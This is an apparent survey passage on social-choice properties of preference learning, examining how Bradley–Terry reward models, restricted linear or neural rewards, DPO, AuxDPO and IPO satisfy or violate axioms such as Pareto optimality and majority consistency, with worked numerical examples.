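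Defining Pareto efficiency as respect for every pair on which all recorded comparisons agree would make it impossible to satisfy on some datasets. Suppose annotators chose a over b 100 times, b over c once and c over a once, and made no other comparisons. The comparisons of each pair are unanimous, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking respects them all. Solving the first-order condition for Bradley–Terry gives the order a ≻ c ≻ b, with neighboring rewards about 2.3 apart. This ranking agrees with the 100 comparisons of a and b and contradicts the other two.

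Their definition instead requires dominance across the whole dataset. Candidate a dominates b if a won more of their direct comparisons than b did and if, against every other candidate x, a has strictly more wins and strictly fewer losses than b. Pareto efficiency then requires β_a ≥ β_b. The proof is by contradiction. If the fit gave a the lower utility, swapping the two utilities would raise the likelihood of the data, because the candidate with more wins and fewer losses would then have the higher utility. But the original utilities already maximize the likelihood, so this is impossible. The proof assumes only that F is strictly increasing.

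The strict inequalities make this definition slightly too narrow for the running example. All five annotators prefer b to c, but b and c each have two wins and three losses against a, so b does not dominate c. The exchange argument still works because swapping the rewards of b and c leaves the comparisons with a equally likely, while the five votes for b over c are more likely when b has the higher reward. For complete rankings, the Borda theorem gives a cleaner proof of Pareto optimality. An annotator who prefers b to c and c to some x also prefers b to x. So if everyone prefers b to c, then b does at least as well as c against every other candidate and wins every comparison with c, which makes its Borda count higher by at least 1.

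Monotonicity took more work to prove, and Noothigattu and colleagues call it their main result. If a dataset gains comparisons in which a beats b and otherwise stays the same, their axiom requires that, for every candidate x, β_a − β_x not fall and β_b − β_x not rise. This is stronger than winner monotonicity, which protects only the top candidate. Maximum likelihood satisfies the axiom whenever F is strictly increasing, differentiable and log-concave.

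The idea can be shown with three candidates, with a's utility fixed at zero. When a gains wins over b, b's utility can't rise. If it did, the old utilities would explain the new wins better than the new utilities do, and would fit the other comparisons at least as well. For any given utility of b there is a best utility for c, and because log F is concave, c's best utility rises and falls with b's. This relation doesn't depend on the number of comparisons between a and b, so when b's utility falls, c's falls too, and both end up lower relative to a. The general proof, which is by contradiction, takes all the candidates that supposedly gained on a and shows that moving them back together would increase the likelihood.

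The theorem also covers an annotator who changes a ballot. If one of the two people with b ≻ c ≻ a moves a up to second place, a has one fewer defeat by c and one more win over c. Both changes raise a relative to every other candidate. The Borda score of a rises from 6 to 7, matching b's, and the two fitted rewards become equal.

Monotonicity does not restrict how a change in the comparisons between two candidates affects the relative ranking of two others. Noothigattu and colleagues drew random datasets with four candidates and varied only how often b beat c. In one dataset, this reversed the order of a and d, although no comparison involving either had changed.

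### Which counterexamples need unequal counts

Bradley–Terry violates PMC on a dataset from Noothigattu and colleagues in which a beats both b and c by 3 to 2 and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities rank a ≻ b ≻ c, but Bradley–Terry gives a utility of 0 to a, 0.316 to b and −1.256 to c, so it ranks b first. Thurstone's model produces the same order. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that every model with a differentiable, strictly increasing and strictly log-concave F violates PMC on some dataset.

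In this example, annotators compared b with c 11 times and the other pairs 5 times each. Ge and colleagues accordingly describe the results as strongly dependent on varying the number of comparisons. This fairly describes the published examples, but PMC also fails when every pair is compared equally often. If b beats c by only 4 to 1, every pair has five comparisons, a and b have six wins each, and Bradley–Terry gives a and b equal rewards. Switching the one vote for c to b produces the running example, where b has the higher reward and every pair still has five comparisons.

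The proof for the general class doesn't need unequal counts either. It starts from a dataset in which a ties with both b and c, while b beats c by 100 to 1. By symmetry, the fit places a exactly halfway between the other two, with b first. If a then gains a tiny majority over each of them, the majority ranking becomes a ≻ b ≻ c, but the utilities move only slightly, so b stays first. The argument requires only that b beat c clearly, so nine votes to one would also work, with ten comparisons for every pair.

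Noothigattu and colleagues also estimated how often PMC fails. They took three candidates whose majorities form a ranking, drew the three majority shares uniformly between one half and one, and found violations in 16.6% of cases for Bradley–Terry and 17.8% for Thurstone's model. With equal counts, each of the two inequalities for p, q and s holds in one twelfth of cases and they never hold together, so the exact rate for Bradley–Terry is one in six. Real shares are not uniformly distributed, so these rates measure how much of the space of possible votes leads to a violation, not how often training data do.

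Bradley–Terry fails separability, which requires that if two datasets each rank a above c, the combined dataset must do so too. Suppose a beats c by 6 to 4 in both datasets, c beats b by 100 to 1 in the first, and b beats a by 100 to 1 in the second. Each dataset compares b with only one of the other two responses, so the fitted gap between a and c depends only on their 6 to 4 record, and Bradley–Terry places a above c by 0.41 both times. Combining the datasets creates the chain c ≻ b ≻ a, and the fit places c above a by about 3.9. This is consistent with the fact that merging two electorates preserves an estimator's result if both have the same result, because the two datasets here agree about a and c but place b at opposite ends.

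For Bradley–Terry, this failure requires unequal counts. If annotators compare all pairs equally often within each dataset, the rewards follow the Borda count in both. Borda points add, so a candidate with more points than another in each dataset also has more in total. Noothigattu and colleagues found that Thurstone's model, with three candidates and equal counts, still violated separability for about 1.5% of pairs of datasets. Bradley–Terry differs because, with equal counts, its logistic function makes the reward ranking depend only on each candidate's total wins.

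### The case for Borda

A candidate's Borda count, divided by the number of rivals, is the share of them it beats on an average ballot. In the example, that is 70% for b, 60% for a and 20% for c. The Borda count therefore rewards broad support. A rule that satisfies majority consistency must put a first however low the minority ranks it, and some people consider that worse than violating majority consistency, especially for a model that has to serve everyone.

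Noothigattu and colleagues take a similar view of their negative results. They don't consider the counterexamples pathological, and they describe a trade-off in which the fit overrides a weak majority on one pair to preserve a strong preference on another. Borda also can't rank a Condorcet winner last, because a candidate with more than half the votes against every rival has a Borda count above the average. For the same reason, a candidate that loses to every other by majority can't come first.

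A preference is strong in this sense when many people share it, regardless of how strongly each person feels it. Suppose the two annotators with b ≻ c ≻ a value b at 2, c at 1 and a at 0, and the other three value b at 1 and c at 0. If those three value a at 2, the average utilities are 1.4 for b and 1.2 for a, and Borda picks the response with the higher average. If they value a at 10, its average rises to 6. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the fitted rewards are too, and b still comes first. In the second case, the majorities and the average utilities both give the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, but Bradley–Terry ranks b above a.

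Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone will, for some utilities, get the ranking of responses by average utility wrong, even with unlimited data. Preference learning does recover the correct ranking when the differences between people act like well-behaved random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. That condition fails when one response matters enormously to a few people. In their example, an assistant serves college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid program for low-income students. The information takes a little of the majority's attention and may decide whether the others can afford college, but most comparisons favor leaving it out. Majority rule would do no better here, since it is equivalent to the Borda count when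 there are only two options.

Ignoring how strongly people prefer a response can also be a protection. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda gives extreme utilities less weight than an average would, and that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone who claims a utility of a million for a response gets no more influence than his ranking allows.

An annotator can still gain influence by misreporting the ranking. If two of the three annotators who prefer a falsely place b last, the points become 6 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c, and a wins. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that a vote for c over b hurts b, which is what these two annotators want. The same dependence on c weakens the argument from breadth of support. Without c in the dataset, Bradley–Terry would put a's reward 0.41 above b's, because three annotators prefer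 a and two prefer b. With c included, b comes first because of its record against c, which nobody ranks first. In preference training, such a response is often in the dataset only because the model happened to generate it.

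## Why restricted reward models can reverse a unanimous preference

When rewards depend on features that responses share, fitting a Bradley–Terry model can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues proved this for linear rewards, the simplest kind. Training can give the lower reward to the response in a pair that every annotator prefers, even though another linear reward function would rank the pair as they do.

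### Linear social choice

In linear social choice, each response c has a feature vector x_c of d numbers. A parameter vector θ of the same length defines a reward function, and the reward of c is the inner product r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩, the sum of the features weighted by θ. This simplifies a common design in which a language model turns a prompt and response into a vector called an embedding, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of its entries. If training adjusts only the final layer, the reward is linear in the embedding.

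Response a has at least as high a reward as b exactly when ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ ≥ 0. Each pair of responses therefore divides the space of parameter vectors into two half-spaces, one for each order. A ranking is feasible if some θ produces it without ties. Six responses form 15 pairs. When θ is two-dimensional, each pair's boundary is a line through the origin, and 15 such lines create at most 30 regions, so at most 30 of the 720 possible rankings are feasible.

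With only a few responses, the restriction may have no effect. Suppose the three responses of the running example have features (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (0, 0) for c. Then θ = (1.24, 1.55) gives the same rewards as fitting Bradley–Terry with a separate reward for each response. But if the three feature vectors lie on a line in the order a, b, c, only a ≻ b ≻ c and its reverse are feasible, so no linear reward can produce the ranking b ≻ c ≻ a held by two of the annotators.

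Ge and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every annotator's ranking is feasible, as if each annotator had a personal θ. This is a strong assumption about people, but it ensures that Pareto optimality (PO) is always attainable, because any annotator's own θ agrees with every unanimous preference. A negative result is therefore more telling, since a rule that violates PO could have selected a linear reward that satisfies it.

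Even under the assumption, the majority ranking can be infeasible. In an example with three features, six responses each have 1 or −1 in one feature and 0 in the others, while a seventh has 1/4 in all three. Each of three annotators cares almost entirely about a different feature, so they have three different favorites, but all of them rank the seventh response second. It therefore beats every other response by at least two votes to one. No linear reward can put it first, because if m is the largest absolute value of any entry of θ, the seventh response's reward is at most 3m/4, while one of the other six has a reward of m.

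*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* argues that the linear assumption is more realistic when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Some evidence suggests that language models represent many high-level concepts as directions in their embeddings. Three principles are also more likely to agree on a pair of responses than a large group of people is. With a PO violation, a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another would then get the higher reward.

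### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers rules that choose θ to minimize

Σ n(a ≻ b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses and n(a ≻ b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b. The loss function ℓ is nonnegative, and ℓ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ) gives Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues prove that such a rule violates both PO and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) if ℓ meets two conditions:

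- ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0);
- ℓ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

The Bradley–Terry loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + t) all meet the conditions. The first condition excludes losses such as max(0, t), for which θ = 0 is optimal and gives every response the same reward.

The proof starts with three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). More than half of the annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, and the rest rank c ≻ b ≻ a. Every pair splits the annotators in the same proportions, so the loss is the same function of each reward gap. Because this function is convex, placing b's reward halfway between those of a and c is never worse than placing it elsewhere. For Bradley–Terry, this is the only optimum, and a has the highest reward. The features give θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a), so θ₁ is positive and θ₂ is zero. For other losses,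 Ge and colleagues show that some split of the annotators keeps θ₁ above a positive constant and θ₂ below another constant.

Next, the proof adds a near-copy of each response:

- a′ = (2 − ε, 1)
- b′ = (1 − ε, 1)
- c′ = (−ε, δε)

ε is a small positive number and δ lies between 0 and 1. The larger group ranks a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the smaller group ranks c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the two groups disagree about every other pair.

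At ε = 0 the copies coincide with the originals. The loss is then four times the loss for three responses plus a constant, so the same parameters are optimal. By continuity, every optimal θ stays close to those parameters for small enough ε. The reward of c is zero, and the reward of c′ is ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂), which is negative for such a θ if δ is small enough. So c ranks above c′, even though every annotator prefers c′. PMC also fails, because the larger group's ranking is both feasible and the majority ranking.

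A strictly convex loss could also fall below ℓ(0) for some positive t and so favor the wrong order. The proof covers this case with one annotator and two responses, where the rule ranks the worse response first.

ε needn't be tiny for Bradley–Terry. The table gives the fit for five annotators, three in the larger group and two in the smaller, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. The optimal parameters are about (0.22, 0.09).

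| Response | Features | Borda count | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2.6 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 2.6 | −0.02 |
| c | (0, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |

Fitting a separate reward to each alternative would rank them by Borda count, with c′ tied with b and well above c. The linear reward model instead predicts that 49.6% of annotators prefer c′ to c, although all five do.

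### A wrong vector in the published proof

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes in a footnote that the proof uses an incorrect but correctable parameter vector for the larger group. Since the model allows only feasible rankings, the proof must give a θ that produces this group's ranking, and it gives (1, 1). But that vector gives c′ a reward of −ε + δε = −(1 − δ)ε, which is negative, so it ranks c above c′. The published calculation omits the minus sign and lists the reward as (1 − δ)ε.

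Using the vector (1, 2/δ) fixes the proof. It gives c′ a reward of −ε + 2ε = ε, which is above c's reward of zero. It also puts the other four responses above c′ in the required order whenever ε is below 1. In the numerical example, this vector is (1, 4), and the rewards of a, a′, b, b′, c′ and c are 6, 5.9, 5, 4.9, 0.1 and 0. Any second entry greater than 1/δ would also work. The vector for the smaller group, (−1, 0), is correct.

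The theorem still holds because the rest of the argument uses only the rankings. *Enforcing Axioms* repeats the vector (1, 1) when it summarizes the counterexample, but its own theorems use different annotators.

The corrected vector, (1, 4), also helps explain the reversal. With it, the larger group values a, b and c at 6, 5 and 0, but rankings don't record that b is nearly as good as a. From two exactly opposite rankings of three responses, Bradley–Terry infers equal spacing, and with these features equal spacing means that only the first feature matters. The larger group prefers c′ to c because it cares mostly about the second feature, and the smaller group prefers c′ because c′ has less of the first.

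### Disagreement as a budget

If all annotators had the same feasible ranking, training could keep lowering the loss by lengthening θ in a direction that satisfies every comparison. When annotators split over a pair, the loss contains a term for each side, so a large reward gap in either direction makes the loss large. If the feature differences of the disputed pairs span the whole space, these terms together limit the length of θ.

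*Enforcing Axioms* describes this limit as a budget. Training allocates the budget to whatever reduces the loss most, which favors comparisons between responses that are far apart in feature space and comparisons whose feature differences point in common directions. A unanimous preference between two similar responses may therefore get too little of the budget to determine how the model ranks them.

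An example with one annotator isolates the effect by imposing the limit directly, requiring θ to have length 1. The annotator's vector is (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is a ≻ c ≻ b. The table gives the Bradley–Terry loss for three choices of θ on each of the annotator's comparisons.

| θ | a over b | a over c | c over b | Total loss |
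|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.998, 0.055), the optimum | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| (0.707, 0.707), which ties b and c | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.49 |
| (0.447, 0.894), the annotator's direction | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.68 |

The optimum gives c a reward of −0.09 and ranks it below b, although the only annotator prefers c. Responses b and c are 0.14 apart, so a θ of length 1 can make their rewards differ by at most 0.14, which keeps their term in the loss between 0.62 and 0.77. Pointing θ along the first feature reduces the loss far more on the two comparisons with a.

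In this example, the problem disappears once the permitted length exceeds about 4.3, because the two comparisons with a are then so nearly satisfied that training gains more by ordering b and c correctly. The example depends on shared parameters, since penalizing the squares of separate rewards would leave their order unchanged.

Ge and colleagues report that the Kemeny rule violates PO when its output has to be a feasible ranking. The budget does not explain this violation, because Kemeny only counts disagreements, and the length of θ does not affect that count. Correcting a unanimous pair may require reversing other pairs, which can add more disagreements than the correction removes.

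### More expressive reward functions

A linear reward might be too rigid. *Enforcing Axioms* tests this by keeping the annotators' reward functions linear while allowing the learned reward function to be more flexible. Its theorems assume that the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

Both PO and PMC can still fail with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, even with only two features and three annotators. Two annotators rank responses only by the first feature, x, and the third ranks them only by the second, y. In every pair but one in the proof's dataset, the response with more x has less y, so the third annotator disagrees with the other two.

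The proof first merges the exceptional pair at the origin and computes the rewards that would be optimal if training could set them freely. It then places the remaining responses so that the function −x − y takes these values. No reward function can have a lower loss than these rewards, so −x − y is optimal. It is also the only optimal polynomial of degree at most k, because k + 1 responses lie on each of k lines, and no other polynomial of that degree takes the required values at all of them and at the origin.

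Finally, the proof shifts one of the two merged responses to (δ, δ), where δ is tiny. This response has more of both features, so all three annotators prefer it to the one at the origin. The optimal polynomial remains close to −x − y and gives the shifted response a lower reward than the one at the origin. A reward that decreases in both features can still agree with the majority on almost every pair because y falls faster than x rises in this dataset.

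A similar theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a line and a linear function on the other, so the reward consists of linear pieces joined at folds. For every fixed width of at least 2, there is a finite bound on the parameters such that networks within the bound violate PO on some dataset. The proof builds a target function with parallel folds, one per hidden unit, and again places the responses so that the target takes the freely optimal rewards. Each strip between folds contains enough responses to force every optimal network to have the target's slope somewhere in that strip. Matching all these slopes requires every hidden unit, so none is left to bend the reward near the one pair on which the annotators agree.

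Both theorems fix the polynomial's degree or the network's width first, and the proof then constructs a dataset on which a reward model of that degree or width violates PO. For polynomials of degree k, the dataset has k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. For networks, it has 27 responses at width 2 and 1,683 at width 10. A wider network might satisfy PO on the same data.

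*Enforcing Axioms* conjectures, but does not prove, that PO can also fail for deeper networks of any fixed depth and width on top of a frozen embedding, and for transformers of any fixed architecture, again with suitable bounds on the parameters. Its proof for one hidden layer relies on counting the regions that a given number of straight folds can create. In a deeper network the folds can bend, so the argument doesn't carry over directly.

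### More detailed features

Developers can also keep the reward function simple and give it a richer embedding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate what this can improve from what it can't. They let p̄ be the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, averaged over their noisy choices. They let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from the given pair. For any reward r computed from the embedding, the loss in excess of the best possible prediction of p̄ is exactly

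E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))],

where Δr is the reward gap and KL here compares two yes-or-no probabilities. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from giving the same features to responses that annotators distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, comes from preferences that no single reward function can reproduce.

In their example, three responses beat one another in a cycle, each by two thirds to one third. Under Bradley–Terry, matching each win requires a reward gap of ln 2. The gaps around the cycle would then add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but for any reward function they must add up to zero. The best reward function therefore gives all three responses the same reward and has an excess loss of 0.057 per pair. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, this loss is entirely agreement cost. If the embedding merges two of them, p̃ is one half for every pair, and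 the loss is entirely embedding loss.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss, with one part for the embedding loss and one for the agreement cost. The first part never rises as an embedding gains detail. The second part grows with the frequency of cycles that the embedding makes visible, and this frequency has a lower bound that never falls as detail increases. They derive a similar bound for DPO. In simulations and on joke ratings, sushi rankings and dialogue comparisons, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

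If a new embedding preserves every distinction the old one made, any reward computed from the old embedding can also be computed from the new one. The added detail therefore can't raise the lowest possible loss on the same comparisons, and these results don't show that it does. If the total loss does rise, the cause must be something else, such as limited data or imperfect fitting. The theorem also restricts the size of the reward gaps, and that restriction changes with the embedding.

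Training the embedding and the reward together doesn't guarantee a good balance either, according to Dong and colleagues. They analyze a loop in which each round makes high-reward responses more common and then refits the model. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and the loop can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. This result does not apply to a single training run on a fixed set of comparisons.

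Majority preferences can form cycles, but unanimous preferences can't if each annotator has a consistent ranking, so some reward function always agrees with every unanimous preference. A more detailed embedding can therefore help with Pareto optimality (PO), because a model that gives two responses the same features must also give them the same reward, even if every annotator prefers one of them.

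### Whether large models escape

Modern reward models are far more flexible than a linear function or a small network, and training usually adjusts the embedding as well. The objection that this flexibility lets them avoid reversing a unanimous preference is a good one for a fixed set of responses. By the Borda result, a model that can set each response's reward independently satisfies PO on complete data. Even a linear reward can do this for up to d + 1 responses if their feature vectors are in general position, meaning that they have no special relation such as three of them lying on a line. An embedding with 768 dimensions could therefore handle 769 responses.

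Datasets are often larger than that. *Axiom Satisfiability* reports an experiment with 500 questions, each with four statements written by a language model and ranked by five people. The researchers froze a 768-dimensional embedding and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward, which reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences. Each question involves three independent reward gaps, so 768 parameters had to fit 1,500 gaps. The features were only part of the cause, because a method that allows small corrections to individual rewards during fitting produced a linear reward that reversed only 0.44%. The experiment doesn't show how a large model would do if training also adjusted its embedding.

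A flexible reward model is also not guaranteed to satisfy PO on new responses. A model that memorized a separate reward for each training response would satisfy PO on those responses but could not score any others. To generalize, it has to treat some responses as similar, so training on a comparison between two responses also changes the rewards of similar ones. Whether the model respects unanimous preferences about new responses depends on the similarities it has learned and the comparisons it was trained on.

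The theorems give little information about the size of the violations. All the constructions for linear, polynomial and ReLU rewards reverse the order of two responses that are very close in feature space, so the reward gap is small. In the example with five annotators, it is 0.018. With a penalty of β = 0.1, that gap makes the odds of c against c′ only about 1.2 times what they were under the reference policy. But responses with similar features can differ greatly in quality. For example, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong while barely changing its embedding.

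## Direct preference optimization as an aggregation rule

The results about fitted rewards also apply to DPO, even though it trains no separate reward model. Every policy corresponds to a reward function, and the policy's DPO loss equals that reward function's Bradley–Terry loss.

### From a reward to a policy and back

Fix a prompt, and suppose that training can choose any probability for each response. For a reward r and a penalty β > 0, define the policy

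π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the penalized objective of RLHF turns it into

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only if π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

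Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula in reverse. Any policy π that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for the reward β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which is DPO's implicit reward. The term β log Z drops out because it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. They also prove that this form loses no generality if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, because each reward function then differs from exactly one reward of this form only by a constant for each prompt.

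Minimizing the DPO loss over all policies is therefore equivalent to minimizing the reward-model loss over all rewards. On complete data, DPO's implicit reward ranks the responses by Borda count. In the running example, the implicit rewards are again 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c, up to a constant. They don't depend on β, which only determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to produce them. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy's probabilities are 51% for b, 38% for a and 11% for c. With β = 0.1, they are 95.5% for b, 4.5% for a and about two in ten million for c.

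DPO thus satisfies the same axioms as Bradley–Terry with separate rewards, namely anonymity, monotonicity and, for complete rankings, Pareto optimality (PO). It also violates the same ones, namely majority consistency, Condorcet consistency, pairwise majority consistency (PMC) and independence of irrelevant alternatives. These results apply to the order of the implicit rewards, which can differ from the order of the final probabilities. If the reference policy made a 30 times as probable as b, a would still be more probable after training with β = 0.1, because training multiplies the odds of b against a by only 21.

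### Policies with shared features

A language model can't set the probability of each response separately. The simplest restricted policy is log-linear: π_θ(y) is proportional to exp⟨θ, x_y⟩, where x_y is the feature vector of response y and Z_θ is the sum that normalizes the probabilities. Suppose the reference policy has the same form, with parameters θ₀. Then

β log[π_θ(a)/π_ref(a)] = ⟨β(θ − θ₀), x_a⟩ − β log(Z_θ/Z_θ₀),

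and subtracting the same expression for b leaves an implicit reward gap of

⟨β(θ − θ₀), x_a − x_b⟩.

This is the gap under a linear reward with parameter vector β(θ − θ₀), and training can reach every such vector by choosing θ. The theorem that convex losses violate PO and PMC with linear rewards therefore applies to DPO with log-linear policies. Ge and colleagues proved the theorem for reward functions, and its extension to DPO is an inference from the two lines above. The inference requires that the reference policy is also log-linear, as the uniform policy is, because otherwise the gap contains a term that training can't change.

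In the earlier example with six responses, DPO with a log-linear policy and a uniform reference policy therefore makes c more probable than c′, even though all five annotators prefer c′.

### DPO as a misspecified estimator

In two-stage RLHF, developers can use a reward model that is more flexible than the policy. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine the consequences when people's choices really do follow a Bradley–Terry model with some true reward r*. They prove that DPO selects, from the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, the r that minimizes

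Σ n(a, b) · KL(σ(r*(a) − r*(b)) ‖ σ(r(a) − r(b))),

where n(a, b) is the number of comparisons of a with b, and KL compares two yes-or-no probabilities. If the class can express r*, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, some pairs must fit badly, and the counts determine which.

Their example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and the three probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of y₁ therefore lowers that of y₂, and the probability of y₃ always lies between them. The reference policy is uniform. Under the true rewards, people prefer y₁ to y₃ 73% of the time. If comparisons of these two vastly outnumber the rest, DPO matches that figure by raising θ, which ranks y₂, the best response, last.

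In the exact solution to the example, the reversal begins once annotators compare y₁ with y₃ more than about 3.65 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, which is not an extreme imbalance. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Method | Comparisons of y₁ with y₃ for each comparison of another pair | Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
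| DPO | 1 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO | 10 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| RLHF with the true reward | any number | 9%, 66%, 25% | 1.42 |

With ten times as many comparisons of y₁ and y₃, DPO produces a worse policy than the one it started from. RLHF can't do this if its reward model is accurate, because it can always leave the policy unchanged, which incurs no penalty. Scarce data and poor optimization can't explain the failure, since the example assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum. Nor can a reference policy that rarely produces the best response, since the reference policy here is uniform.

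DPO violates Condorcet consistency in this example. Majorities prefer y₂ to both other responses, and the policy class contains policies that rank it first. The example doesn't violate PMC, because the class can't produce the majority ranking y₂ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₃, or PO, because no preference is unanimous. The violation is more severe than any in the Borda result because y₂ comes last, which never happens to a Condorcet winner under Borda.

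It is less clear how badly this affects large models. Gopalan and colleagues argue that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so its policy class can't express most reward functions. But they note that parameters typically far outnumber training pairs. A large model may therefore be able to fit nearly any set of preferences in its training data, in which case the distortion would mainly affect responses outside the data.

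Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable adjustment to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. Without a constraint, these adjustments could account for all the comparisons and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore penalizes adjustments that would change the policy RLHF chooses, according to an approximation that is accurate for large β. To avoid the penalty in the example, the adjustments for y₁ and y₂ must be equal. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into adjustments of (1.5, 1.5, 0) and implicit rewards of (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Their sum fits every pair perfectly, so y₂ ranks first regardless of the counts.

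AuxDPO brings DPO closer to RLHF, but RLHF also violates some of the axioms. The sum of the adjustments and the implicit reward can express any reward function, so on complete data it follows the Borda count and can still overrule a majority. AuxDPO also does not guarantee PO, because a restricted policy can reverse a unanimous preference even when the reward model satisfies PO. In the example with six responses, separately fitted rewards put c′ about 0.70 above c, as all five annotators want. But applying the approximation to these rewards, with a log-linear policy and a uniform reference policy, gives c′ an implicit reward 0.017 below that of c, almost the same as the gap of 0.018 under DPO.

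### How trained models order the pairs

All these results describe the minimum of the loss, which real training may never reach. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a trained model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On validation pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, two DPO-trained models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Tulu 2, reached only 42%. Correcting for length, which by itself lowers a text's probability, raised the figures to 54% and 53%. Perfect optimization would have produced a median accuracy of 97% to 99% across the tested values of β, depending on the model and whether length was corrected for.

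Accuracy was also low on training data. The researchers used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons of assistant responses. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs when the validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mostly because training widened the gap between responses in pairs that the reference model already ordered correctly.

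The reference policy explains much of this. If it makes the rejected response eᶜ times as probable as the preferred one, training corrects the order only when the implicit reward gap reaches βc, where the loss on that pair is −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a gap of zero and a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1 and c = 50, the gap has to reach 5 and the loss has to fall below 0.007. A c of 50 is plausible for long responses, because differences in log-probability add up word by word. The pairs that were hardest to correct were substantially longer, which fits this explanation.

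Low ranking accuracy is therefore not evidence that DPO violates an axiom. The implicit reward can rank a pair correctly when the model's probabilities do not, and even the exact optimum ranks some pairs incorrectly. The measurements do show that a trained model can be far from the optimum the theorems describe.

The figures for training pairs come from 2024 and from models that were small for the time. More recently, Gopalan and colleagues trained models on the UltraFeedback dataset and measured accuracy on held-out pairs, testing how often each model favored the better response on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. DPO raised accuracy relative to the base model by 14.3% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 8.2% for Qwen3 0.6B. AuxDPO raised it by 32.4% for the Llama model and 18.4% for the Qwen model.

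### Identity preference optimization and newer losses

Like the reward-model loss, the DPO loss may have no finite minimum when annotators are unanimous, and training can then push the probability of a rejected response toward zero however large β is. Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids this by giving each comparison a fixed target. Its loss is

( log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] − 1/(2β) )².

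*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as penalized reward maximization, with a response's reward equal to its average probability of beating a response drawn from the reference policy. If all responses are equally likely to be drawn, this reward gives the same ranking as Borda count. In the running example the rewards are 0.63 for b, 0.57 for a and 0.30 for c, so IPO also puts b ahead of a, the Condorcet winner.

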